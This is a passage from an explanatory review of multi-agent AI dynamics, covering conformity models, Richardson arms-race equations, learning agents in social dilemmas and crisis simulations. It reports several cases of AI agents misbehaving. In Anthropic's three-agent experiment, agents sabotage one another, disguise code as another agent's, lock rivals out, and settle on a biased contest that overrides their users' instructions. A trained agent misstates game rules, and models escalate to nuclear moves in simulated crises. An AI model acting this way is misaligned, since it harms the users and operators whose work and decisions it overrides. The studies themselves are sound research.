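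In mixed groups, a single Pro agent beat the Flash-Lite agents by 0.11 points per round. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents by 0.33. To explain this, suppose that Flash-Lite agents choose a predictable side with probability ½ + ε and Pro agents choose the opposite side with probability q. If Pro agents make up a share f of the group, the two tendencies balance when

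2ε(1 − f) = (2q − 1)f

Chong and colleagues estimated ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, which puts the balance at f = 0.14, or between one and two of the 11 agents. With more Pro agents than that, the side they prefer becomes the crowded one. Each setting had only one to three runs, and the single Pro agent's lead was smaller than its standard error. The loss with six Pro agents is clearer, but it does not show that they were exploiting the others' habits. Any shared rule that led six of the 11 agents to choose the same side would produce a similar loss, because they would be the majority.

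In other tests, more capable models were better at avoiding one another. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told models that they were playing against copies of themselves in two-player games that reward players for choosing different actions. Several small open models scored close to the worst possible result, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the Nash benchmark. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have helped them choose different roles. In the naming test by Ballestero and colleagues, copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 12% of the time when they were supposed to differ, compared with 42% for the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

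### A model of conformity

In the naming game, all the options were equally good. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied what happens when agents prefer one option but see a majority for the other. Let m be the share of agents supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, so that m runs from −1 to 1. An agent that sees the others' opinions chooses A with probability

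P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

This adds a bias h, which is positive if the model prefers A, to the majority-following formula in the section on synchronisation. As before, β measures the pull of the majority. If we count A as +1 and B as −1, an agent's average choice is tanh[β(m + h)]. A large population is at rest when this equals the current opinion:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

For β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses A 60% of the time. The equation has three solutions.

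| m | Share supporting A | What happens nearby |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 99% | Opinion returns to this point |
| −0.20 | 40% | Opinion moves away |
| −0.93 | 3.5% | Opinion returns to this point |

If fewer than 40% of agents support A at the start, the population ends up almost entirely behind B, although every agent has a mild preference for A. Two stable states exist only if β is greater than 1 and the bias is smaller in size than

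h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

At β = 2 this limit is 0.27, which corresponds to choosing A 74% of the time when the others are evenly split. At β = 3 it is 0.43, which corresponds to 93%. A strong enough pull can therefore trap a group in an opinion that its members would almost always reject if their peers were evenly split.

De Marzo and colleagues fitted the formula to nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, and simulated groups of 50 agents. At each step, one agent read a shuffled list of the others' opinions and chose its own. Groups of Gemma 3 27B that began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each side, and when 90% did, virtually all stayed with it. With "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", every group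 ended up supporting renewable energy, whatever the initial split. For Gemma, over 60% of opinion pairs fell in the region with two stable states, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Further simulations with all nine models confirmed that the calculated boundary of this region separates pairs that can trap a group from those that can't.

A committed minority, like those in the naming game, can change a group permanently even if the minority later leaves. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, the equations imply that about 28 stubborn supporters of B per 100 ordinary agents remove the stable state near A. The population then moves to B and stays there after the stubborn supporters leave. Moving it back takes only about 11 stubborn supporters of A, because the ordinary agents are already biased toward A. In the Gemma experiments, 35 stubborn agents permanently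 changed the opinion of 50 others on the gender question, but even 225 had no lasting effect on the energy question.

"Misalignment" in this study means that a group holds the opposite opinion from the one it reaches when it starts evenly split. This need not be harmful, since the opinion pairs include cats and dogs. The set-up also encourages conformity, because the agents saw only a list of who supported what. They read no arguments and had no memory, even of their own last opinion. In Yang's debates, where agents did exchange arguments, some groups stayed divided. The formula held across five prompt wordings and groups of up to 500 agents, although changes in wording moved some opinion pairs across the boundary.

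### Mixed models, randomisation and reservations

Mixing models reduces crowding, and the reduction is larger when there are more independent kinds of model. Suppose 100 agents each request a shared resource half the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between requests from copies of the same model and none between requests from different models. The standard deviation of total demand is 23 if all the agents use one model, 16 if they are split equally between two, and 11 if they are split equally among five, compared with 5 if all the agents are independent.

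Different models' choices are partly correlated. In the naming test, different models matched 8% of the time when rewarded for differing, far less than copies of the same model but twice as often as people. Ross and colleagues compared how seven models traded in 64 market scenarios, after removing the part of each trade that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, and having the same provider made no significant difference. Using models from several leading companies may therefore reduce correlation less than a designer expects.

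Johnson reports that when capacity is below about half the number of agents, model diversity and learning increase overload compared with agents that request independently at exactly the right average rate. That baseline is hard to beat. The result does not support using copies of one model, because identical agents that learned did worst under scarcity.

A designer can address correlation directly by having each agent request the resource at random, with a chosen probability p. With 100 agents and capacity for 50, independent requests at p = 0.5 cause overload in 46% of rounds. Lowering p to 0.4 cuts this to under 2%, but leaves a fifth of the capacity idle on average.

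Language models are poor at randomising for themselves. Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number, but the Pro agents' choices matched the obvious rule (choose A if the number is below one half) only 58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Ballestero and colleagues found that raising the temperature to its maximum reduced matching, but models still did worse than people. It worked better to have each model list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, which cut matches between copies from 26% to 12%. Mori and Johnson suggest letting the model set the request rate while ordinary software makes the random choice.

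A reservation system can make the number of agents acting at once vary less than if they decided independently. If a rota lets exactly 50 of 100 agents act in each round, one agent's turn makes another's slightly less likely. The correlation is then −1/99, and the formula gives a variance of zero. But someone must run the rota and decide who goes first, and agents may book capacity they don't need. The booking system can also be flooded, like Anthropic's job queue, unless it limits how often each agent can make requests. Mori and Johnson mention queues and auctions but do not test them.

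These measures do less against conformity. A rota does not affect opinions, and mixing models helps only if their biases differ. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models lean the same way across topics. Collecting each agent's answer before it sees the others' would prevent those answers from influencing it, although the researchers did not test this.

### Whether deployed agents are more varied

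Copies of an agent in laboratory experiments often start at the same moment with the same prompt, while deployed agents have different users, histories and tools. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments. In Mori and Johnson's study, even a one-sentence personality could greatly change how often an agent requested a resource.

Modest differences in context, however, may not be enough to make copies of a model choose differently. Ballestero and colleagues gave models the age, occupation and other characteristics of 50 real participants. When the task was to differ, copies still matched more often than people did, and the added characteristics did not improve results for pairs of different models.

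Agents with different histories may also act alike because they receive the same news. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which language models normally brought the price closer to the asset's true value, so similar behaviour helped. They then told every agent in commentary that the asset's fair-value estimate was 25 to 30% too high. When language models did all the trading, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. A price feed, an outage notice or a popular piece of advice could similarly lead agents that usually behave differently to act alike.

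In a large population, even a small remaining correlation matters. With 10,000 agents and p = 0.5, independent choices give demand a standard deviation of 50. A correlation of 0.01, far below the 0.16 that Chong and colleagues measured, raises it to about 500. An operator can estimate r from request logs without knowing how the agents reason, by rearranging the variance formula:

r = [Var(A)/(Np(1 − p)) − 1]/(N − 1)

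Daily routines and common deadlines would raise this estimate too, but they strain capacity in the same way as similar reasoning does.

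## Feedback models of escalation and learned conflict

Agents escalate a conflict only by reacting to each other, whereas they can crowd a resource without noticing one another. Their reactions form a feedback loop, and the conflict grows or fades depending on how strongly each side responds. This is true whether the agents learn or follow fixed rules.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, began modelling the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. In the standard form of the model, x and y are the levels of arms on the two sides:

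dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, and a and b measure the burden of each side's own arms. The constants g and h represent the two sides' grievances, and each is negative if that side is content.

To see when the loop runs away, follow one disturbance around it.

1. With y fixed, x settles where ky − ax + g = 0, which is at (ky + g)/a.
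2. If y rises by 1, x therefore settles k/a higher.
3. By the same reasoning, that rise in x makes y settle (l/b)(k/a) higher.
4. A disturbance of 1 thus comes back as kl/(ab), which engineers call the loop gain. Below 1, each echo is weaker than the last. Above 1, each is stronger.

The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reach the same condition from the full equations. Let X be the distance of x from its equilibrium. Eliminating y gives

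d²X/dt² + (a + b) dX/dt + (ab − kl)X = 0

Its solutions grow or shrink as exp(λt), where λ = ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]. Both values of λ are negative exactly when ab > kl, and the equilibrium is then stable. If ab < kl, one value is positive and the arms levels diverge from equilibrium.

In both cases below, each side has a burden of 0.5, a grievance of 2 and a starting level of 20. The cases differ only in how strongly the sides react to each other.

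| Year | Reaction 0.3 (loop gain 0.36) | Reaction 0.7 (loop gain 1.96) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 13.7 | 71.5 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 212 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 1,628 |

The second case can escalate even without grievances. If both sides are content (g = h = −2), their arms still grow from 20 to 84 in ten years, because each reacts to what the other already has. They disarm only if they start below 10. Richardson suspected that much apparent aggression was defensiveness of this sort.

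Adding a third side can also destabilise a stable pair, as Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. In the first case, a side facing two rivals has a combined reaction of 0.6, which exceeds its burden of 0.5. If each side instead reacts only to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, the balance is always stable. Richardson rejected this version as a full description of nations because arms races do happen, but a designer could use it in a program.

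Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. Assuming that the two alliances had equal coefficients, Richardson estimated that k exceeded a by about 0.73 per year and that spending would have held steady at about £195 million. Spending exceeded that level by £4 million in 1909 and by £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million in the next four years, roughly doubling each year.

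This close fit is weak evidence for a feedback loop, because it rests on four yearly changes. Smith notes that such growth could also come from each country's own arms industry, or from both sides responding to a third party. Later studies found limited evidence of stable Richardson equations in military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to follow such a pattern from 1962 to 1997, but it then broke down. Richardson said the equations show "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so they describe simple programs better than governments.

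### When reactions come late

A delay can destabilise even a pair with a loop gain below 1. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, assume that both sides act on arms levels from a time τ ago. When ab > kl, the balance is stable only if τ is less than

π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

This limit is 1.96 years for the stable pair in the table. Faria and Martynyuk's formula corrects an earlier analysis that put the limit three times too high.

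They describe the result as a threshold beyond which peace is impossible even if both sides want it. But the difference between the sides becomes unstable first, with one overshooting while the other falls back, like the drivers who kept swapping routes. The result also depends on each side responding late to its own burden. If only news of the rival is late, a pair with ab > kl stays stable however long the delay. A program that responds to its own burden immediately is therefore safer than one that reviews everything on the same slow schedule.

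### The Amazon price spiral

In 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, drove the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, above $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen recorded the episode in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), a blog post reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

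The product of the two multipliers, 1.268, plays the same role as Richardson's loop gain. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, so they doubled roughly every three days. When Eisen's laboratory first noticed the book, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91, which implies that bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million. At this rate, bordeebook's price would reach its peak of $23.7 million after ten more rounds.

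Each rule made some sense alone. profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor for new copies. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy one from another seller if it received an order, so it needed a margin. But with profnath's multiplier at 0.9983, any markup above 0.17% would have started a spiral. Neither program had a price cap or any other restraint like the burden in Richardson's equations.

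The programs did not learn, so they applied the same multipliers at $2 million as they would have at $20. A learning program might have detected that nobody was buying. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. If both rules had stayed in place, the price would have passed $23 million again after 51 rounds.

### Retaliation after a misread move

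In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat is the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other agent's last move. Two such agents cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake. Suppose that Agent 2 once misreads Agent 1's cooperation as defection:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates, but misreads Agent 1's move |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates |
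| 4 | Cooperates | Defects |

They continue to alternate. With the payoffs from the first section (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), each now averages 2.5 per round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore mutual cooperation or leave both defecting. If mistakes keep happening at random, the agents eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations and average 2.25, the same as if they chose each move by tossing a coin, though this takes longer when mistakes are rarer.

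Tit-for-tat answers each defection with one defection, so its loop gain is 1 and a dispute neither grows nor fades. Forgiveness lowers the gain. If each agent ignores a third of the defections it sees, a dispute lasts three rounds on average. When agents misread 1% of moves, the long-run average payoff is 2.98 for these forgiving agents, compared with 2.25 for strict tit-for-tat.

An agent that forgives too often can be exploited. If it forgives with probability f, a partner that defects once gains 2 immediately and loses an average of 3(1 − f) in the next round. With patient agents and these payoffs, the partner therefore does better by defecting when f exceeds one third.

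### Why independent learners defect

Unlike tit-for-tat agents, independent learners start without a rule for reciprocating and have to discover one. Each learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. Defecting always earns more against a fixed partner, so both learners shift toward defection.

Cooperating raises a learner's total payoff only if its partner reacts strongly enough. If both agents cooperate half the time, cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by 1.5 in the current round. The learner gains 3.5 in the next round if the partner cooperates rather than defects. If the partner reacts only to the last move, the learner's cooperation must therefore raise the partner's chance of cooperating by at least 43 percentage points. An untrained partner has not learned to react that strongly, and by the time it might have, both agents usually defect.

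*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) reports 50 training runs on an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Independent learners ended with an average of −1.98 per round, which means that both defected almost all the time.

Learners can also discover more active forms of hostility. In a 2017 study, Leibo and colleagues trained independent neural-network agents and found that they learned to disable their rivals more often when resources were scarcer.

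Language models start out more cooperative, but ordinary reinforcement learning can remove that cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained open models from several families on three two-player games, and average rewards ended at the level of greedy play in all three. In one game, Trust-and-Split, coins are worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, and the agents have to exchange messages to find out who values them more. The trained agents were honest about their private information but still claimed all the coins.

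### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

Foerster and colleagues' remedy, known as LOLA, is to have each agent consider how its behaviour will change what its partner learns. Let θ¹ and θ² be the two agents' parameters and V¹ and V² their expected total rewards. An ordinary learner adjusts θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent instead tries to increase V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the partner's predicted next learning step. For small steps, the change in θ¹ is

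δ∇₁V¹ + δη(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²

where δ and η are step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to each agent's parameters. The first term is ordinary learning. In the second, ∇₂V¹ measures how a change in the partner would affect Agent 1's reward, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how Agent 1 can alter the partner's next step.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, and 81% of their play was consistent with tit-for-tat. In a separate test, a LOLA agent paired with an independent learner earned −1.28, and its partner earned −1.54. Both did better than independent learners paired with each other, although the LOLA agent gained more.

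LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. The original method also needs the partner's parameters. In a coin-collecting game where agents cooperate by taking coins of their own colour, the share of such coins fell from about 80% to 60% when LOLA agents had to estimate these parameters. Piche and colleagues add that LOLA requires too much computation for large language models.

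They used a cheaper successor, Advantage Alignment, which changes how an agent scores its own actions. An action's advantage A is how much better it turns out than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. Agent 1 learns from the adjusted score

A¹ₜ + βγSₜA²ₜ

where Sₜ is a discounted sum of Agent 1's past advantages, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the adjustment. If Agent 1 has done well recently, Sₜ is positive and the formula rewards actions that help Agent 2. Otherwise it penalises them. Suppose an action costs Agent 1 one point and gives Agent 2 two. If βγSₜ is 0.8, the score is −1 + 1.6 = 0.6, so Agent 1 learns to repeat the action. If it is −0.8, the score is −2.6.

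The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split for agents based on a small Qwen model.

| Training | With the same kind of agent | With a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Rewarded for the pair's total | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

Agents trained to maximize the pair's total reward did best together but were easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment got somewhat less reward but were harder to exploit. A new agent trained to exploit a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate instead. The same kind of training against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B taught a small agent to misstate the rules, for instance by claiming that scissors beat rock.

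The method is not yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model family failed. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which competing companies would probably not share. The experiments had only two players, although *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups.

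Anticipating a partner's learning can also make exploitation worse. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a "shaper" that updated its parameters only after watching its partner learn through five episodes. Both agents used a small Gemma model. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended with 3.96 points per round and its partner with 0.10, although the partner could have guaranteed itself 1 by always defecting. The shaper first cooperated enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating.

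In a stag hunt, the same method helped both agents. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each because they usually settled on hunting hare, while a shaper and its partner each earned 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also got mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by changing the shaper's rewards so that this was its best outcome. Shaping other agents is therefore safe only if the shaper's incentives favour a good joint result.

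Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that cooperated without any built-in model of how their partners learn. The agents played half their games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. They were not told which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves and adapt within the game.

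Weis and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism in stages. An agent trained on the random strategies learned to adapt to each partner. A second agent learned to exploit that adaptability by pushing the first to cooperate more than the second did. When two exploiters met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both ended up cooperating. Agents that knew their partner's identity, or trained only with another learner, ended up defecting against each other.

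Whether practising against varied partners helps depends on how the partners vary. Piche and colleagues trained agents against earlier versions of themselves, but the agents still became greedy in every run without the Advantage Alignment term. Playing against earlier versions of itself may give a greedy agent too few chances to discover that reciprocity is beneficial. Weis and colleagues used small networks playing one two-player game, so it is uncertain whether the varied training of large language models has the same effect.

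### From pairs to large populations

Even without further training, language models differ in how they respond to defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which successful strategies spread, and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, with disastrous results against hostile opponents, while Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Payne (2026) summarises these results in *AI Arms and Influence*, which looks for similar styles in simulated nuclear crises.

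Retaliation is harder to aim in a large group, because punishing one defector also hurts everyone else. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied such groups with a method from an earlier two-player study, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). They asked three small commercial models to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that served the group. The resulting 9,216 programs played three games of 20 rounds, in which each agent saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round:

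- **Public good:** contributions double in value, and the group shares the result equally.
- **Shared risk:** everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes.
- **Shared resource:** heavy use by everyone in the first round destroys the resource for good.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and tended to copy users with higher payoffs. The table shows the final results, averaged over 100 simulations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

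| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Group-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

The figure of 23% is no better than universal defection, which would score about 24% in that game.

The payoffs help explain why group size matters. A contribution of 1 to the public good returns 2/n to the contributor, who therefore loses a net 0.5 in a group of 4 and 0.97 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, who then do well enough for others to copy them. If half the population is group-minded, this happens in about one in every 16 groups of 4, but practically never in groups of 64.

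The models also failed under different conditions. In the public-good game, groups made up entirely of selfish Gemini strategies still achieved good welfare, while mostly selfish GPT groups came close to the worst possible result. But in the shared-resource game with 64 agents, even Gemini's group-minded strategies reached only half the maximum.

In these experiments, the language models wrote programs to play the games instead of playing themselves. The programs could react to earlier rounds but could not revise their own rules. The only learning across games came from the simulated users, who switched models freely and cared only about payoffs. Real users may stay with a familiar product. The programs also had no way to negotiate, identify a defector or build a reputation. The results therefore apply best to anonymous agents that share something like a rate-limited online service, which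 is the example Willis and colleagues use.

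## Escalation experiments with language-model agents

Language models that play directly can at least try to negotiate, unlike the programs that Willis and colleagues studied. Researchers have placed such models in disputes over a shared computer and in simulated crises between states. The models' parameters stayed fixed and each game began with no record of earlier ones, so the models could adapt only in context, within a single game.

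### Three agents with contradictory orders

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same Python backend, each in a different language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Each worked from its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. It ran the experiment because it had seen similar behaviour in real use.

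With every model tested, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They interfered with programs and with access to the machine, and sometimes disguised their code as another agent's. No agent had been told to cause harm or meant to at the start. The conflict began when agents mistook the side effects of another agent's task for an attack, much as a tit-for-tat player can mistake cooperation for defection. Unlike a tit-for-tat player, these agents grew more aggressive as the dispute went on.

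Anthropic sorted the endings into four types:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part any longer |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on when time ran out |

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

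Agents that made peace had usually worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions. They left written apologies, removed their hostile code and asked a human to step in. But the 98% figure describes only how episodes ended, and some truces came late. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out, then undid the lockout and negotiated. Such a lockout could still matter to an operator if it made the server unusable before the truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can use force sooner.

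A truce can also leave users worse off than they realise. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three languages. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents then conceded and abandoned their users' instructions. This settled the dispute peacefully, but the agents had made a decision that belonged to their users.

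All three agents in an episode were copies of the same Claude model, so the experiment provides little evidence about disputes between different companies' models. It also doesn't show how much of the fighting happened because the agents didn't know about one another. Comparing them with a group that knew about one another from the start would help to measure this.

### Eight simulated nations

The first experiments with language models as national leaders used older systems. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of one model directed eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day the nations exchanged messages and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another language model then described the consequences. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack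 or no incident, and the researchers ran each combination of model and starting scenario ten times.

They gave every action a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. The table shows the results when there was no opening incident.

| Model | Average daily score per nation | Nuclear strikes per run, all nations |
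|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base did not receive the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm, and Rivera and colleagues do not consider it typical of deployed models. The escalation score has a weakness, because GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-4-Base even though GPT-4-Base launched 17 times as many nuclear strikes. Under the scoring rule, about half of GPT-3.5's total came from posturing.

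Every model escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. Most of the increases between the first and last days were not significant either. In some runs, escalation scores jumped by more than 50% in one turn. Military capacity rose steadily with every model, which Rivera and colleagues call arms-race dynamics. This is weaker evidence of feedback between nations than the term suggests, because capacity would also rise if each nation armed regardless of what the others did. The researchers suspect that the models simply equated military spending with security.

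The version without an opening incident was not entirely neutral, because the prompts gave the nations histories and goals. Some nations wanted to change the world order, while others wanted to preserve it. Rivera and colleagues warn that such details probably affected the results.

In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and did not adjust meaningfully to differences between opponents.

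A newer comparison with people is less alarming. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and lists of actions that university students had received in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of first-round decisions and 16 to 33% of second-round decisions. Every model chose more severe actions in the second round, but the students escalated too, so some of the increase probably came from the exercises themselves. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, and an observer who read only those explanations could have missed the escalation.

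### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne's 2026 study is the most detailed of these experiments. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with the stronger nuclear arsenal and the other with the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 moves described in words and did not see the values in this table.

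| Part of the ladder | Moves | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Withdraw from forward outposts |
| Status quo | 1 | 0 | Return to positions before the crisis |
| Conventional pressure | 11 | 3 to 100 | Sanctions, then ground attacks |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Weapons test, then a tactical strike |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several strikes, or a threat to destroy cities |
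| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1,000 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher value generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two values. A lead of five points won the game. Otherwise, play stopped after 40 turns or at an earlier deadline. Each model received a record of its opponent's last five turns and a longer record of major deceptions.

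No model made a concession in about 650 choices. The mildest move any of them chose was a return to the starting positions, in 6.9% of cases. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may make surrender harder to learn than escalation. A simpler possible explanation is the scoring, since the models could see the balance of territory and a side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose ground.

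Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". To tell whether the threats helped or hurt, we would need to know how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

### What the 95% figure counts

News reports and commentaries differ on whether 95% of Payne's games involved nuclear signalling or the use of tactical nuclear weapons. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), contains both versions, with signalling in the headline and tactical use in a quotation from Payne.

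Both figures come from the paper, and each corresponds to 20 of the 21 games. At least one side reached the level of nuclear signalling (125 or higher) in every game, and both sides did in 20. At least one side also reached 450 or higher, which Payne labels "tactical use", in 20 games. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

However, 450 is a threshold on the ladder, and some moves above it are only threats. A side that threatened to destroy cities (850) would count as having used tactical weapons even if it had fired nothing. Payne mentions three times when a state made a threat this severe before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The totals also include moves that the program made more severe by accident. The number of games with a deliberate nuclear strike could therefore be somewhat lower than 20.

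The figure is also per game rather than per player. Claude reached 450 or higher in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

### Deadlines

Nine of Payne's games had only the general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the prompt included a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. The win rates below exclude games in which a model played itself.

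| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average move, no deadline | Average move, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved much differently when there was a deadline. It reached 450 or higher in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. In the last turn of one game, it reasoned that it was behind, had no later turn to recover, and would certainly lose unless it escalated.

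GPT-5.2's shift away from restraint was more damaging because its opponents had adapted to that restraint. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced, predicted that it would hold back again, and then faced GPT-5.2's most extreme move. Adapting in context helps an agent only while its opponent's behaviour stays the same, and a deadline gives the opponent a reason to change.

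Each win rate is based on four to eight games. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. Another included a warning about the destruction of the state and the statement that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from these differences.

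Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect of a deadline in a much simpler game. Two agents repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The payoffs were ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma. Every game lasted at most ten rounds, but in most conditions the agents did not know this. Four models played 20 games each in every condition.

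| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Two agents, told there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two agents with public messages, unknown length | 42.5% |

Game theory predicts that agents who know which round is last will attack in round one. In round ten, the last round, attacking yields a higher payoff whatever the other agent does, because no rounds follow. Both agents can foresee this, so restraint in round nine earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. On average, the agents remained peaceful for 1.7 rounds before one attacked. Since the first attack ended the game, Chupilkin measured how readily agents start a conflict, not how far they escalate it.

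Messages reduced attacks in this game, but they are not a reliable remedy. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to one another but still all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time.

### Accidents that look like aggression

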